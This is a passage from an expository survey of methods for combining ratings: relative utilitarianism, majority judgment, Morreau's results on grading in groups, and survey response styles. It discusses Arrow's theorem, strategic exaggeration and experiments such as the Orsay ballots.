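An item is redundant if some lottery over the remaining items is exactly as good to every rater. Output C is an example, if the scores measure utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. A coin toss between A and B is worth 5 to P and 7 to both Q and R, the same as their scores for C. The weakened condition requires that the group's ranking of the other items not depend on what raters think of redundant ones. If C changed to match a lottery with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B, the group's ranking of A and B would have to stay the same.

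Stretching satisfies this axiom because the value of a lottery lies between the values of the items in it, so a redundant item can't extend anyone's range. D is not redundant, because Q gives it a 0 and gives A, B and C scores no lower than 6, so no lottery over those three is as bad for Q as D. The axiom therefore doesn't apply to D, and the reversal D causes is allowed. Dhillon and Mertens say the main change to Arrow's condition is to drop the requirement that the group ignore how strong people's preferences are.

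Börgers and Choo give a simpler set of axioms that makes it easier to see where the equal weights come from. They start from Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If the raters and the group all rank lotteries in an orderly way, and the group never goes against a unanimous preference, then the group must rank items by a weighted sum of the raters' utilities. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, which could be higher for people with unusual opinions, to protect minorities, or lower for people with bad taste.

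Börgers and Choo exclude the first possibility by requiring that the relative weight of two raters depend only on those two raters' preferences. They exclude the second by requiring that a rater's weight stay the same when the rater changes their mind about a redundant item. This second requirement is stronger than it looks, because with enough items a chain of such changes leads from any set of preferences to any other, so a rater's weight can't depend on their preferences at all. Anonymity then makes all the weights equal. The proof needs at least three raters and more than six times as many items as raters. That many items is plausible when the items are tax codes, but not in most elections.

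### Equal influence

The most natural defence of the rule is that it gives every rater the same influence. Each rater can add at most one point to any item's lead over another, whether their ratings range from 0 to 10 or only from 6 to 8.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, turn this into an axiom. They measure how strongly someone prefers X to Y by the change in probability that would matter as much. P, for instance, values getting C instead of B as much as a 50-point increase in the percentage chance of getting A, P's favourite, rather than B, P's least favourite. Now suppose that two people disagree about X and Y with equal strength *d*, and that everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark require the group to be indifferent too. Harsanyi's theorem has already made the group's ranking a weighted sum, so if the two people's weights are *w*₁ and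 *w*₂, this means

*w*₁*d* − *w*₂*d* = 0

and the weights must be equal.

They acknowledge that this measure of strength is a normative judgement. It treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". In support, they cite Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on ethical principle, not scientific demonstration. Someone who shares his scepticism about comparing minds can therefore accept the rule as a policy of treating people equally.

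But raters have equal influence only over their whole range, and the group may be choosing between two items that some raters score close together. With D on the list, P adds a full point to A's lead over B, while Q and R each subtract only a quarter of a point. P outweighs Q and R combined, so the rule doesn't give the three raters equal influence on the choice between the two leading items.

One could also equalise other units. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call people's utilities comparable when a single unit of measurement fits them all. They show that relative utilitarianism, Harsanyi's sum and the Nash rule all add up utilities that are comparable in this sense. The Nash rule multiplies people's gains, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. The three methods use different units and can rank the same items differently, so choosing between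 them takes a further economic or moral argument.

Stretching removes the simplest reward for exaggeration. With two items, an honest voter who writes 6 and 5 and a strategic one who writes 10 and 0 both get 1 and 0 after stretching. But voters can still gain by exaggerating their ratings of items in the middle. When only A, B and C are on the list, P can raise C from 5 to 10, which lifts C's total from 1.5 to 2 and ties it with B, P's least favourite. If everyone votes strategically, the rule turns into approval voting, as range voting does.

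### Raters who barely care

The obvious drawback of equal influence is that a rater who hardly cares about the outcome gets as much weight as one who cares greatly. Suppose a rater gives three items 7, 7 and 7.1. Stretching turns these into 0, 0 and 1, the same scores that someone who wrote 0, 0 and 10 would get. If the rater had written 7 three times, they would have had no influence, so a difference of 0.1 that may be accidental gives them full influence.

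Peitler and Schlag give an example in dollars, although they present it as a point in the rule's favour. A firm charges students $20 and adults $35, but would charge both $30 if separate prices were banned. Measured by what the goods are worth to buyers beyond the price they pay, the ban makes students lose $7,500 in total and adults gain $18,750, so it benefits buyers overall. To stretch these gains and losses, Peitler and Schlag set each buyer's best case at a price of zero, which is the firm's cost, and the worst at a price so high that they buy nothing. On this scale, the ban lowers the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. With equal numbers of each, the students' loss is bigger, so the rule rejects the ban. It would accept the ban if students made up less than about 29% of the buyers.

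Peitler and Schlag defend the lower weight on the adults' money as making up for compensation that the adults could pay the students out of their savings but in practice won't. Still, a dollar saved by an adult counts for much less than a dollar saved by a student, only because adults have more at stake in the market as a whole.

Defenders of stretching can reply that the scores can't show which raters barely care. Q could have given 6, 8 and 7 out of either indifference or reserve, and by Jevons's argument no record of Q's choices could show which. Giving everyone the same range is then a reasonable policy for a group that doesn't know who cares more.

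This reply is strongest when the scores express wishes on a scale with no agreed meaning. It holds only if the range of a rater's scores carries no information about how strongly they feel, and that may be false. If the instructions define 0 as useless and 10 as perfect, Q's narrow range is some evidence that Q saw little difference. The reply is weaker still when the scores are estimates of quality, because Q's scores for other outputs can show that Q found these three nearly equal. Stretching the three scores to fill the scale discards that judgement.

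### Whether the rule avoids comparing people

Relative utilitarianism seems to let a group escape Arrow's theorem without comparing its members. Dhillon and Mertens wrote that the theorem had led many economists to conclude that comparisons between people were indispensable, and that their own result proved this false. On this view, a group can do without comparisons if it gives up independence.

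Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that this route also depends on comparisons between people. When the list is A, B, C and D, the gap between A and B is all of P's range and a quarter of Q's, however they rescale their scores. Saying that the gap takes up more of P's range than of Q's already compares two people, even though it assumes nothing about how their points correspond.

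Independence rules out such comparisons because calculating the share requires the rater's best and worst scores, which may belong to other items. Baccelli formulates a weaker condition that relative utilitarianism meets, under which the group's order of X and Y can depend on the size of each rater's range as well as the scores for those two items. Relaxing independence thus allows comparisons that the full condition excluded. Arrow made this point himself in 1967, writing that irrelevant alternatives are potentially useful because "they may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

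Baccelli concludes that every acceptable way out of Arrow's theorem compares something about people, and that we have to choose what to compare. The Borda count, for example, compares how many items each rater places between X and Y, though that number is hardly a measure of welfare.

He seems right about this, but a total needs stronger comparisons than the ones we can make without further assumptions. We can calculate that A and B are a quarter of Q's range apart, but it doesn't follow that a quarter of Q's range should count for as much as a quarter of P's. That requires a further assumption, such as Karni and Weymark's principle of impartiality, which has the same role here as the equal worth of points in range voting.

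### When errors cancel in a large population

If some people really care more than others and nobody knows who they are, stretching every rater to the same range introduces errors. With enough voters, these errors may cancel. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, works out when this happens.

Let *c*ᵢ be the true worth of voter *i*'s whole range, in units that are comparable across people. The real benefit of an item is the average of *c*ᵢ*s*ᵢ(*x*) over all voters, whereas the rule uses the average of *s*ᵢ(*x*). If *g*ᵢ is the gap between X and Y in voter *i*'s stretched scores, the rule misjudges X's average lead by the average of (*c*ᵢ − 1)*g*ᵢ. Pivato assumes that the *c*ᵢ vary independently from one voter to the next, with an expected value of 1 and a variance below some limit σ². The errors then average out as the number of voters grows. The winner's average benefit falls short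 of the best item's by more than δ with a probability below *p* whenever the number of voters exceeds

8σ² / (*p*δ²)

For example, suppose σ² is 1, so that strength of feeling can vary by as much as its own average. Slightly more than 16,000 voters are then enough for a 95% chance of coming within 0.1 of the best possible average. Fewer may be enough, since the formula gives only an upper bound on the number needed.

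A more general version of the theorem covers unstretched scores and allows voters to misjudge their own utility. The misjudgements must average zero, be independent between voters and be unrelated to the *c*ᵢ. In Pivato's illustration, where utilities lie between −9 and 9, an electorate of 600,000 has a 99% chance of choosing an item that falls short of the best by at most 1.1% of the total range. A large number of voters therefore helps when adding unstretched scores as well as stretched ones.

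The assumption about expected values is demanding once the scores are stretched, although Pivato calls his statistical assumptions mild. In the general theorem it is only a convention, because if some voter's *c*ᵢ has an expected value of 2, one can double that voter's utilities and halve the constant. Stretched scores have a fixed range and can't be rescaled this way, so the assumption requires every voter's range to be worth the same in expectation, whatever the voter prefers. For a related result about rules such as the Borda count, Pivato explicitly requires that voters with some rankings not systematically have stronger preferences than voters with others.

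To see what happens otherwise, take 100,000 copies each of P, Q and R, with only A, B and C on the list. If a point on the original scale is worth the same to all of them, A is the best choice, by 22 points to 16 in every trio, but stretching elects B. Everyone who prefers A cares a great deal and everyone who prefers B cares little, so the errors all favor B, and adding another million copies would not help. If the strong and weak feelings were scattered at random among the 300,000 voters, B would almost certainly be the best choice, since two thirds of them prefer it to A.

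Real decisions often look like the first case. A new runway may save many passengers a few minutes each and make life miserable for the few thousand people who live beside it. If the only options are to build it or not, stretching everyone's ratings to the same range gives each passenger the same weight as each resident.

Plain totals, by contrast, go wrong when people who share an opinion also share a habit of scoring. For instance, A's supporters might come from a region where everyone writes 0s and 10s, and B's from one where people stay between 6 and 8. Stretching corrects for that habit. So which method does better in a large population depends on whether opinion is correlated with strength of feeling or with how people use the scale, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

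## Majority judgment: taking the median of verbal grades

Range voting and relative utilitarianism both add up points, but they differ on how large each rater's points should be. Majority judgment avoids that question by taking a median instead of a sum. Raters give each item a grade in words, such as Good or Poor, and the item's final grade is the median, the middle grade when all its grades are listed from best to worst. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, two mathematicians in Paris, proposed the method for elections and for juries that judge wine, skating or music. The method requires level comparability, which means that Good must stand for the same degree of merit whoever writes it, but it doesn't require a common unit.

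### From grades to a ranking

Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, recommend that the ballot ask a precise question. In a presidential election, it could ask what kind of president each candidate would be, all things considered, and offer seven answers from Outstanding down to To Reject. They call a candidate's median grade the majority-grade, because a majority of voters think the candidate deserves at least that grade and a majority think the candidate deserves at most that grade. With an even number of voters, the majority-grade is the lower of the two middle grades.

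Two items often have the same majority-grade. Majority judgment then removes one copy of that grade from each item's list and compares the medians of the remaining grades. If those are also equal, it repeats the step. Two items tie only if their lists of grades are identical.

In 2015 a jury of six at the Université Paris-Dauphine used the method to rank applicants for doctoral fellowships. Two of the applicants had these grades:

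| | Grades, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Applicant B | Excellent, Very Good, Very Good, Very Good, Very Good, Good |
| Applicant C | Excellent, Excellent, Very Good, Very Good, Good, Passable |

B and C both have the majority-grade Very Good. Removing one Very Good from each list leaves the middle grade unchanged. Removing another leaves B with Excellent, Very Good, Very Good and Good, and C with Excellent, Excellent, Good and Passable. The lower middle grade is now Very Good for B and Good for C, so B ranks higher. A majority vote would have put C ahead, since three jurors graded C above B, two graded B above C and one gave both the same grade.

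With thousands of voters, a shortcut can rank two candidates who have the same majority-grade. In a French poll before the 2012 presidential election, François Hollande and François Bayrou both had the majority-grade Good. For Hollande, 45.05% of the grades were above Good and 43.28% were below it. For Bayrou, 34.06% were above and 40.71% were below. The largest of these four percentages determines the order. Here it is the 45.05% of grades above Good for Hollande, so he ranks higher. If the largest had been a candidate's percentage below Good, that candidate would have ranked lower.

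### A common language instead of a common unit

Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, object to adding points because the steps on most scales are unequal. In diving, for example, going from 9 to 9½ is much harder than going from 4½ to 5. Denmark's schools try to correct for this by giving their six grades the values 12, 10, 7, 4, 2 and 0, but few scales are designed this carefully.

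Suppose the raters agree on what the grades mean, but the numbers attached to them are arbitrary. Changing the numbers in the same way for everyone, without changing their order, should then not affect the result. Balinski and Laraki prove that a final grade meets this condition only if it is the grade at a fixed position in the sorted list of grades, such as the highest, the third highest or the median.

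The scores of raters P, Q and R show how renumbering the grades can change the order of the totals. The original totals for A, B and C were 22, 16 and 19, and the medians were 6, 8 and 7. Suppose every rater's 5s become 1s, 6s become 2s, 7s become 6s and 8s become 9s. The totals become 14, 18 and 13, which moves B from last to first and C from second to last. The medians become 2, 9 and 6, in the same order as before.

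Balinski and Laraki choose the middle one of the fixed positions, for a reason Francis Galton gave in 1907. If the final grade is anywhere else, a majority of the raters think it too high or a majority think it too low.

Balinski and Laraki say that majority judgment overcomes Arrow's theorem. It meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for scores or grades, but so do range voting and infinitely many other methods. Their distinctive claim is that escaping the theorem depends on raters sharing a common language of grades. They take Arrow's theorem to mean that a group without such a language can't reach consistent decisions. They also prove a version of the theorem, which shows that no method of combining grades gives a stable result if each rater's grades may be relabelled separately.

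Balinski and Laraki also insist that a grade is not a measure of satisfaction. A judge may dislike a wine and still give it a high grade. In the 2002 French presidential election, left-wing voters would have hated to see the conservative Jacques Chirac beat the socialist Lionel Jospin, but were delighted to see him beat Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far right. Their satisfaction with a Chirac victory depended on his opponent, but they would probably have graded him Fair or Poor in both cases. Balinski and Laraki concede that if voters do change their grades when a candidate enters or leaves, Arrow's problem comes back.

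This makes voting more like estimation, though a candidate's merit is a strange thing to estimate. In a review of Balinski and Laraki's book, Paul Edelman pointed out that two voters could agree about a politician's honesty, policies and likely effects, yet one could choose Excellent and the other To Reject because they disagree about abortion rights. Balinski and Laraki answer that judging wine is subjective too. At a famous tasting in 1976, eleven experts gave one wine scores from 2 to 17 out of 20. Those scores are good evidence that wine grades aren't objective, but they don't show that the experts used the scale in the same way.

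### The Orsay experiment

In *The Majority Judgement*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) announced a test of the method for 22 April 2007, the day of the first round of the French presidential election. Voters at three polling stations in Orsay, a town near Paris, could also grade all twelve candidates on a six-grade scale. *Balinski & Laraki's Orsay Range Voting experiment*, a page on a website that promotes range voting, reports that 1,752 people took part, or 74% of those who voted officially at those stations. Nineteen ballots were invalid, leaving 1,733.

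Bayrou, the centrist, had the best majority-grade in Orsay. Nationally, he did not reach the second round, which Nicolas Sarkozy won. But Bayrou also had the highest average in Orsay when the grades counted as points, so the experiment does not show that medians and totals choose different winners.

The ballots are more informative about how people grade. Among the 1,733 there were 1,705 different ones. More than a third of the voters gave their highest grade to at least two candidates, which an ordinary ballot forbids. Only 14% used all six grades, and nearly half never used Excellent. The averages were similar at all three polling stations:

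| Average number per ballot | Excellent | Very Good | Good | Passable | Poor | To Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precinct 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Precinct 6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Precinct 12 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

Balinski and Laraki take this as evidence that voters understood the grades in much the same way, but the evidence is weak. The three rows would also match if half the voters in each precinct were strict and half were lenient. In addition, all three precincts were in one town.

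The political scientist Steven Brams, who favours approval voting, suspects that people used the middle grades only because nothing was at stake. Balinski and Laraki reply with a vote that mattered, in which sixteen members of a university council graded three candidates for a fellowship A, B or C. Only five avoided B altogether. That is encouraging, but colleagues on a council may feel constraints that anonymous voters don't.

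### What exaggeration can achieve

Suppose three raters think an item deserves 3, 6 and 6. The mean is 5 and the median is 6. If the first rater reports 0 instead of 3, the mean falls to 4 but the median stays at 6.

A rater whose honest grade is below the median can't lower it by exaggerating, because the grade is already on the low side of the middle. The rater could only raise the median, by reporting a grade above it. Likewise, a rater above the median could only lower it. Only the rater in the middle can move it both ways. With nine judges, the number who can raise the median and the number who can lower it add up to at most ten, while for an average they can add up to eighteen.

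Honesty is therefore every rater's best policy, assuming each rater wants the item's final grade to be as close as possible to the grade he or she thinks is right. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The rater who thinks the item deserves 3 would like the final grade to be lower than 6 but cannot lower it. A rater who thinks 6 is right already has the ideal result.

This is a plausible aim for a wine judge. Voters, however, usually care who wins. Suppose three of them honestly grade two candidates as follows:

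| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First voter | 8 | 9 |
| Second voter | 5 | 7 |
| Third voter | 9 | 4 |
| **Median** | **8** | **7** |

X wins. The first voter thinks highly of X but slightly prefers Y. If this voter gives X a 0, X's median falls to 5 and Y wins. Gibbard's theorem implies that no such method can rule this out when there are three or more candidates.

The damage is smaller than with totals, though. The first voter could pull X down but could not push Y up, and Balinski and Laraki prove that this is true of any voter in that position. Suppose X is ahead of Y, and a voter who prefers Y can lower X's median. That voter's grade for X must be at or above X's median, which is at least as high as Y's. The voter's grade for Y is higher still, so it is already above Y's median and raising it has no effect. With totals, the same voter could do both. Balinski and Laraki also analysed the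 scores from a figure-skating competition. They found that if the scores had been added up, any one of the nine judges could have produced exactly the final order he or she preferred. Under majority judgment, the judges had far fewer opportunities to manipulate the result.

They also reply that if everyone exaggerates as much as possible in an election between two candidates, the one the majority prefers wins. In the example that is Y, whom two of the three voters graded higher.

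### A supporter who should have stayed at home

Felsenthal and Machover were among the method's early critics, in *The Majority Judgement voting procedure* (2008). Much of the criticism since then has been that an extra ballot can hurt the candidate it supports, and that a candidate can win even when most voters prefer a particular rival.

Under majority judgment, a rater can make the option they prefer lose by voting, which is called the no-show paradox. Suppose four raters give A a 6, while two of them give B a 9 and two give B a 5. The lower of B's two middle scores is 5, so A wins by 6 to 5. A fifth rater then gives A a 10 and B a 9. A's median is still 6, but B now has three 9s out of five scores, so B's median rises to 9 and B wins. The fifth rater prefers A, but their ballot made A lose. This can't happen with totals, because a ballot that scores A above B always adds more to A's total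 than to B's.

*Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) counts this among the most important flaws a voting method can have, since it might discourage people from voting. Balinski and Laraki reply that every method that always elects a candidate who beats each rival in a majority vote has the same paradox. They also argue that among methods that use grades, only those that add up points avoid it, and these are easy to manipulate. In *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting* (2020), they add that the paradox is impossible in practice, and that it can't occur at all with only three grades.

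A single ballot will rarely matter in a large electorate. But if each of the five raters in the example represents 1,000 people, a bloc of 1,000 supporters harms A just as much. Juries may also be very small. When Balinski and Laraki tested their method at a wine competition near Bordeaux in 2006, each wine had five judges or fewer.

Laslier (2018) argues in *The strange "Majority Judgment"* that choosing the candidate with the best median amounts to deciding which half of the population to neglect. Suppose two voters give A a 10 and B a 7, two give A a 4 and B a 0, and one gives A a 5 and B a 6. B wins with a median of 6 to A's 5, even though four of the five voters prefer A by 3 or 4 points each and the fifth prefers B by only 1. The totals are 33 for A and 20 for B.

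In *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, Balinski called Laslier's account of the method very strange. The main defence of majority judgment is that majority voting has a worse flaw, which Balinski and Laraki call the domination paradox. One candidate's grades dominate another's if, when both sets are sorted from best to worst, they are at least as good at every position and better at one or more. In their example with seven voters, four put A one grade above B, and three put B several grades above A. B's grades dominate A's, yet a majority vote elects A. Majority judgment never ranks a dominated candidate first. In *Electoral reform*, Laraki (2022) makes the same criticism of approval voting.

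This is a good argument against majority voting, but it doesn't answer the case of the five voters. Neither candidate dominates there, because A's grades are better at four of the five positions and B's grade is better only in the middle. Adding up the grades also ranks a dominating candidate above the one it dominates, and in this case it elects A.

### One strict rater

Majority judgment elects B in the example of P, Q and R, where the medians are 6 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C. P's strong preference for A, which decided the totals, has no effect here, because the middle score for each output comes from Q or R.

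Now suppose that Q is a stricter rater and scores everything 3 points lower.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Q, strict | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| R | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| **Median** | **6** | **5** | **5** |
| **Total** | **19** | **13** | **16** |

A now has the best median. Q still prefers B to C and C to A by the same amounts, but Q's stricter grading has made Q's least favourite output the winner. Each total has fallen by 3, so the order of the totals is unchanged.

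Raters who spread their scores widely can therefore distort a total, but strict raters don't. Strictness can distort a median, though an uneven scale doesn't if it is uneven in the same way for everyone. To trust this median, we need to know that Q's 5 for B expresses less approval than a 6 or higher from P or R would, which is a comparison of levels.

Balinski and Laraki argue that verbal grades help because two voters who write Excellent have more in common than two who rank the same candidate first. A voter may rank a candidate first and still think them mediocre. They regard a voter's severity or leniency as an opinion that a democracy ought to respect. This is reasonable if Q thinks less of all three outputs than R does. But if Q thinks exactly as R does and reserves the word Good for better work, the table presents a difference in vocabulary as a difference in judgement.

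### Jack, Jill and their examiners

In *Grading in Groups*, the philosopher Michael Morreau (2016) works out how far such differences can undermine a group's conclusions. He begins with two job candidates. Jack has a B on each of two tests, and Jill has a B and a D. Anyone who sees only the grades will choose Jack.

The examiners first marked the tests in percentages, then converted the percentages to letters. Mr. Easy gives a B for anything from 60% up to some point above 89%. Ms. Measly requires 85% for a B and may give a D for anything up to 65%.

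| | Mr. Easy | Ms. Measly |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63%, so B | 88%, so B |
| Jill | 89%, so B | 64%, so D |

Jill's average percentage is higher than Jack's, as is her better result than his better one and her worse result than his worse one. If the examiners had compared notes, they would have preferred her.

Morreau states the general problem by separating what graders think from what they write. Each grader has a fairly precise estimate of every item's merit, and thresholds that divide the range of merit into intervals, one for each grade. Whoever combines the grades sees only the letters. What this person can infer about the estimates depends on what they know about the thresholds.

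He calls a method of combining grades sound if it never creates a false impression like the one that favoured Jack. To define this precisely, we first choose a way to combine the graders' estimates, such as averaging them. The method is sound if, for every set of estimates that could lie behind the grades, the combined estimates rank X above Y whenever the method does. The same must hold when the method ranks X at least as high as Y.

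A sound method exists if everyone is known to have the same thresholds. In Morreau's example, two graders use only A, C and F, and keep B and D for compromises. Merit runs from 0 to 1, an A starts at 0.8, a B at 0.6, a C at 0.4 and a D at 0.2. If one grader gives an A and the other a C, the item gets a B. This is always the right grade for the average of their estimates. The first estimate is at least 0.8 and at most 1, and the second is at least 0.4 and below 0.6, so the average is at least 0.6 and below 0.8. The other combinations work in the same way, and the method also meets Arrow's conditions, restated for grades.

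### How Arrow's theorem comes back

At the opposite extreme, nobody knows anything about the thresholds, and each grader may have any thresholds, whatever the others have. Morreau proves that in this case we can learn only a ranking from a grader's letters.

Suppose a grader gives three essays an A, a B and a C. The grader's estimates of their merit could be 90%, 70% and 50%, with thresholds of 80% for an A, 60% for a B and 40% for a C. The same estimates could also produce an A, a D and an F, if an A started at 88%, a B at 80%, a C at 75% and a D at 60%. Such thresholds always exist as long as the two sets of grades put the essays in the same order. (The proof assumes that there is always another degree of merit between any two, and that merit has no highest or lowest degree.) We therefore can't infer a larger gap between the grader's estimates from an A and an F than from an A and a C.

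The theorem follows from the lemma and Arrow's result. Morreau assumes that there are at least three items, that the graders might rank them in any order, and that the method always produces a complete comparison, respects unanimity and has no dictator. He also assumes that how the combined estimates rank any two items depends only on the estimates for those two, as it does with averages. Suppose that a method with these properties were sound.

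1. All the sets of estimates that could lie behind a given set of grades would have to lead to the same group ranking. If two of them disagreed about X and Y, the method would be wrong about one of them whatever it did with that pair.
2. By the lemma, the graders' rankings alone settle which estimates could lie behind their grades.
3. The graders' rankings would therefore determine the group's ranking, and one can check that the procedure leading from the first to the second would meet all of Arrow's conditions.
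4. Arrow proved that no such procedure exists, so the method can't be sound.

The argument resembles Sen's proof that cardinal scores are useless without comparisons between people. Here, uncertainty about what the words mean destroys the information, but people can reduce that uncertainty. Expert panels do so by defining their grades, discussing hard cases and holding calibration meetings.

The theorem covers only the extreme case of total ignorance, in which a grader might call almost anything Excellent. It doesn't apply if we know, for example, that two graders' thresholds are never more than ten points apart, and Morreau says that much remains to be learned about the cases in between. Soundness also rules out false impressions in every possible case, so without it they are possible but may still be rare. Morreau knew of no study of how often they occur.

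Morreau is nevertheless doubtful about majority judgment in large elections. Balinski and Laraki expect campaigns and media coverage to teach the public what the grades mean. Morreau thinks this unlikely in a country as diverse as India or the United States, and nobody could train voters the way one trains a panel. Survey researchers can correct people's answers afterwards with anchoring vignettes, but officials who corrected ballots would be tampering with them. The one solution he allows is that voters' thresholds in a large electorate might scatter around a common norm, so that strict and lenient voters cancel each other out.

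### When varied standards do no harm

Morreau later tested a version of this idea with the philosopher Aidan Lyon. In *The Wisdom of Collective Grading*, Lyon and Morreau (2017) call soundness too strong a demand and ask how well a group does on average. They simulated a panel of experts picking the 10 most probable of 100 events. The true probabilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 points, cut off at 0 and 100%. Each expert's estimate of an event's probability contains a random error, typically of about 10 points, and the expert's thresholds turn the estimate into a grade. An event's collective grade is the median of the experts' grades, and the panel picks the 10 events with the best collective grades, breaking ties at random. The panel's score is the share of the true top 10 that it finds.

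Lyon and Morreau compared three arrangements, using from 2 to 10 grades:

- Under a symmetric consensus, everyone has the same evenly spaced thresholds. With five grades, these are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
- Under random interpretations, each expert has separate thresholds, drawn at random.
- Under a random consensus, everyone has the same thresholds, but these are drawn at random too.

Random interpretations did about as well as the symmetric consensus, and better with two or three grades. The random consensus was generally the worst, although it also beat the symmetric one with two grades. With two grades, the symmetric experts have a single threshold at 50%, and about half of the events lie above it. Using more than five grades brought little further improvement. Averaging the experts' precise estimates was slightly better than any system of grades.

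The pattern held with larger errors, different panel sizes, and errors that grew with the number of grades, but it was weaker in some other conditions. When most events were very probable, all three arrangements did poorly. With probabilities from a real forecasting project, the symmetric consensus always did at least as well as random interpretations.

Lyon and Morreau tentatively suggest that a group with varied thresholds draws more distinctions than a group with uniform ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because a median is always one of the original grades, so a panel with five grades still sorts the events into at most five classes. A simpler explanation is that the median also averages out the thresholds. If the estimates contained no errors and the number of experts were odd, an event would get a collective grade of at least B exactly when most experts gave it at least a B,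 that is, when its probability was at least their median threshold for a B. A panel with mixed thresholds would therefore give the same results as a panel that had agreed on the median thresholds. The median of several random thresholds is seldom extreme, whereas a random consensus imposes on everybody a single draw that may well be extreme.

In an earlier simulation, the effect of shared thresholds between grades depended on where they were set. Morreau and Lyon (2016), in *How common standards can diminish collective intelligence*, modelled three physicians who use the grades low, medium and high to find the most probable of 30 possible disorders. Over 2,000 runs in which most disorders were improbable, shared thresholds of 25% and 50% worked best, while shared thresholds of 50% and 75% did worse than giving each physician random ones. These results were reversed when more of the disorders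 were probable. With 10 disorders whose probabilities clustered around 50%, evenly spaced thresholds worked best. A common standard helps if it separates the items the group needs to tell apart, but a panel may not know in advance where on the scale those items lie.

These findings are compatible with Morreau's theorem, because a method can do well on average without being right in every case. But they depend on the kind of rating. The simulated experts all estimate the same probabilities, so apart from random errors they put the events in the same order. When raters agree on the order of two items, different thresholds can make the medians tie but can never reverse their order. Q's strictness could change the winner because P and Q put A and B in opposite orders. Easy and Measly also disagreed about the order of Jack and Jill. The results are therefore much more reassuring for a panel estimating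 risks than for an electorate divided over its candidates.

### Supergrading

Varied thresholds can produce finer distinctions if the group keeps all the grades instead of taking their median. Morreau (2019), in *Supergrading*, illustrates this with three people at a fair who want to find the heaviest ox and can only say "heavy" or "light". One calls an ox heavy if it weighs at least 1,000 kilos, another if it weighs at least 750, and the third if it weighs at least 500. Listing their three verdicts side by side gives what Morreau calls a supergrade.

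| Weight of the ox | Threshold 1,000 | Threshold 750 | Threshold 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,125 kg | heavy | heavy | heavy |
| 875 kg | light | heavy | heavy |
| 625 kg | light | light | heavy |
| 375 kg | light | light | light |

Each person can sort the oxen into only two classes, but together they distinguish all four. We only need to know which of each grader's own terms is higher, so the graders' thresholds can be unknown and their words can differ. Morreau compares this group with one whose members are individually better, each able to sort the four oxen into three classes. But they all draw the lines in the same places and can't separate the two heaviest oxen, so the group has only an even chance of choosing the right one.

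The method needs every grader to be accurate by his or her own standards. If one ox gets "heavy" from the first grader and "light" from the second, while another ox gets the opposite, neither supergrade is higher and at least one grader has made a mistake. Morreau proposes forming subgroups whose members share a standard, taking the median within each to remove errors, and then combining the medians into supergrades. He suggests that clinical trials could score the severity of bowel disease from endoscopy videos this way, on a scale of normal, mild, moderate and severe. One reader would decide only whether a case was worse than normal, another whether worse than mild, and a third whether worse than moderate.

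In the oxen example, adding up points works just as well as supergrading. If "heavy" counts as 1 and "light" as 0, the four oxen score 3, 2, 1 and 0. But their median grades are heavy, heavy, light and light, because the median depends only on the middle threshold of 750 kilos.

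## Cross-national surveys: correcting answers with anchoring vignettes

In the cases so far, all the raters scored the same items. But surveys often ask people to rate their own health, happiness or influence, so each respondent scores a different item. If one country's average is lower than another's, its people may be worse off, or they may be stricter with the scale.

This can reverse a comparison. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state, but they also report the most illness. Bihar has low life expectancy and poor medical care, but its people report very little illness. Americans report even more illness than Keralans do for the same diseases. Taken at face value, these answers would make Bihar the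 healthiest of the three.

### Response styles

A response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review the main ones in *Response Styles in Survey Research*. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, which raises averages. Extreme responding means favouring the ends of the scale, which increases the spread of the answers. Midpoint responding pulls averages towards the middle and reduces the spread.

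Response styles can also make unrelated attitudes look related. In one study that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe, concern about health correlated at 0.28 with ethnocentrism, for no obvious reason. The correlation fell to 0.02 once the researchers controlled for response styles.

The simplest way to measure extreme responding is to count how often a respondent picks either end of the scale. The questions should cover many unrelated subjects, because a respondent may sincerely hold strong views on one of them. Researchers can measure acquiescence by including pairs of opposite statements and counting how often a respondent agrees with both. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas recommend adding unrelated questions to the survey to measure response styles, but they report that different methods don't always agree. When researchers measured acquiescence both with such added questions and with a survey's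 ordinary questions, the two measures were only weakly correlated.

Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, measured both styles in 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. The respondents rated 19 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). Nine of the statements were worded in the opposite direction to the others, so a high average suggests a habit of agreeing more than any consistent opinion. Extremity was the number of 1s and 6s. About a quarter of the variation in each style lay between cultural groups. The rest lay between people in the same group, so correcting for a respondent's culture alone would leave most of the variation in place. (The samples came largely through the researchers' own social networks and community groups, so they don't represent whole populations.)

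Changing the question format did not solve the problem. The same respondents also read 21 short portraits of people and rated how similar they were to each person. Respondents who saw themselves as self-reliant and different from others agreed less with the statements but were more likely to say that the portraits resembled them.

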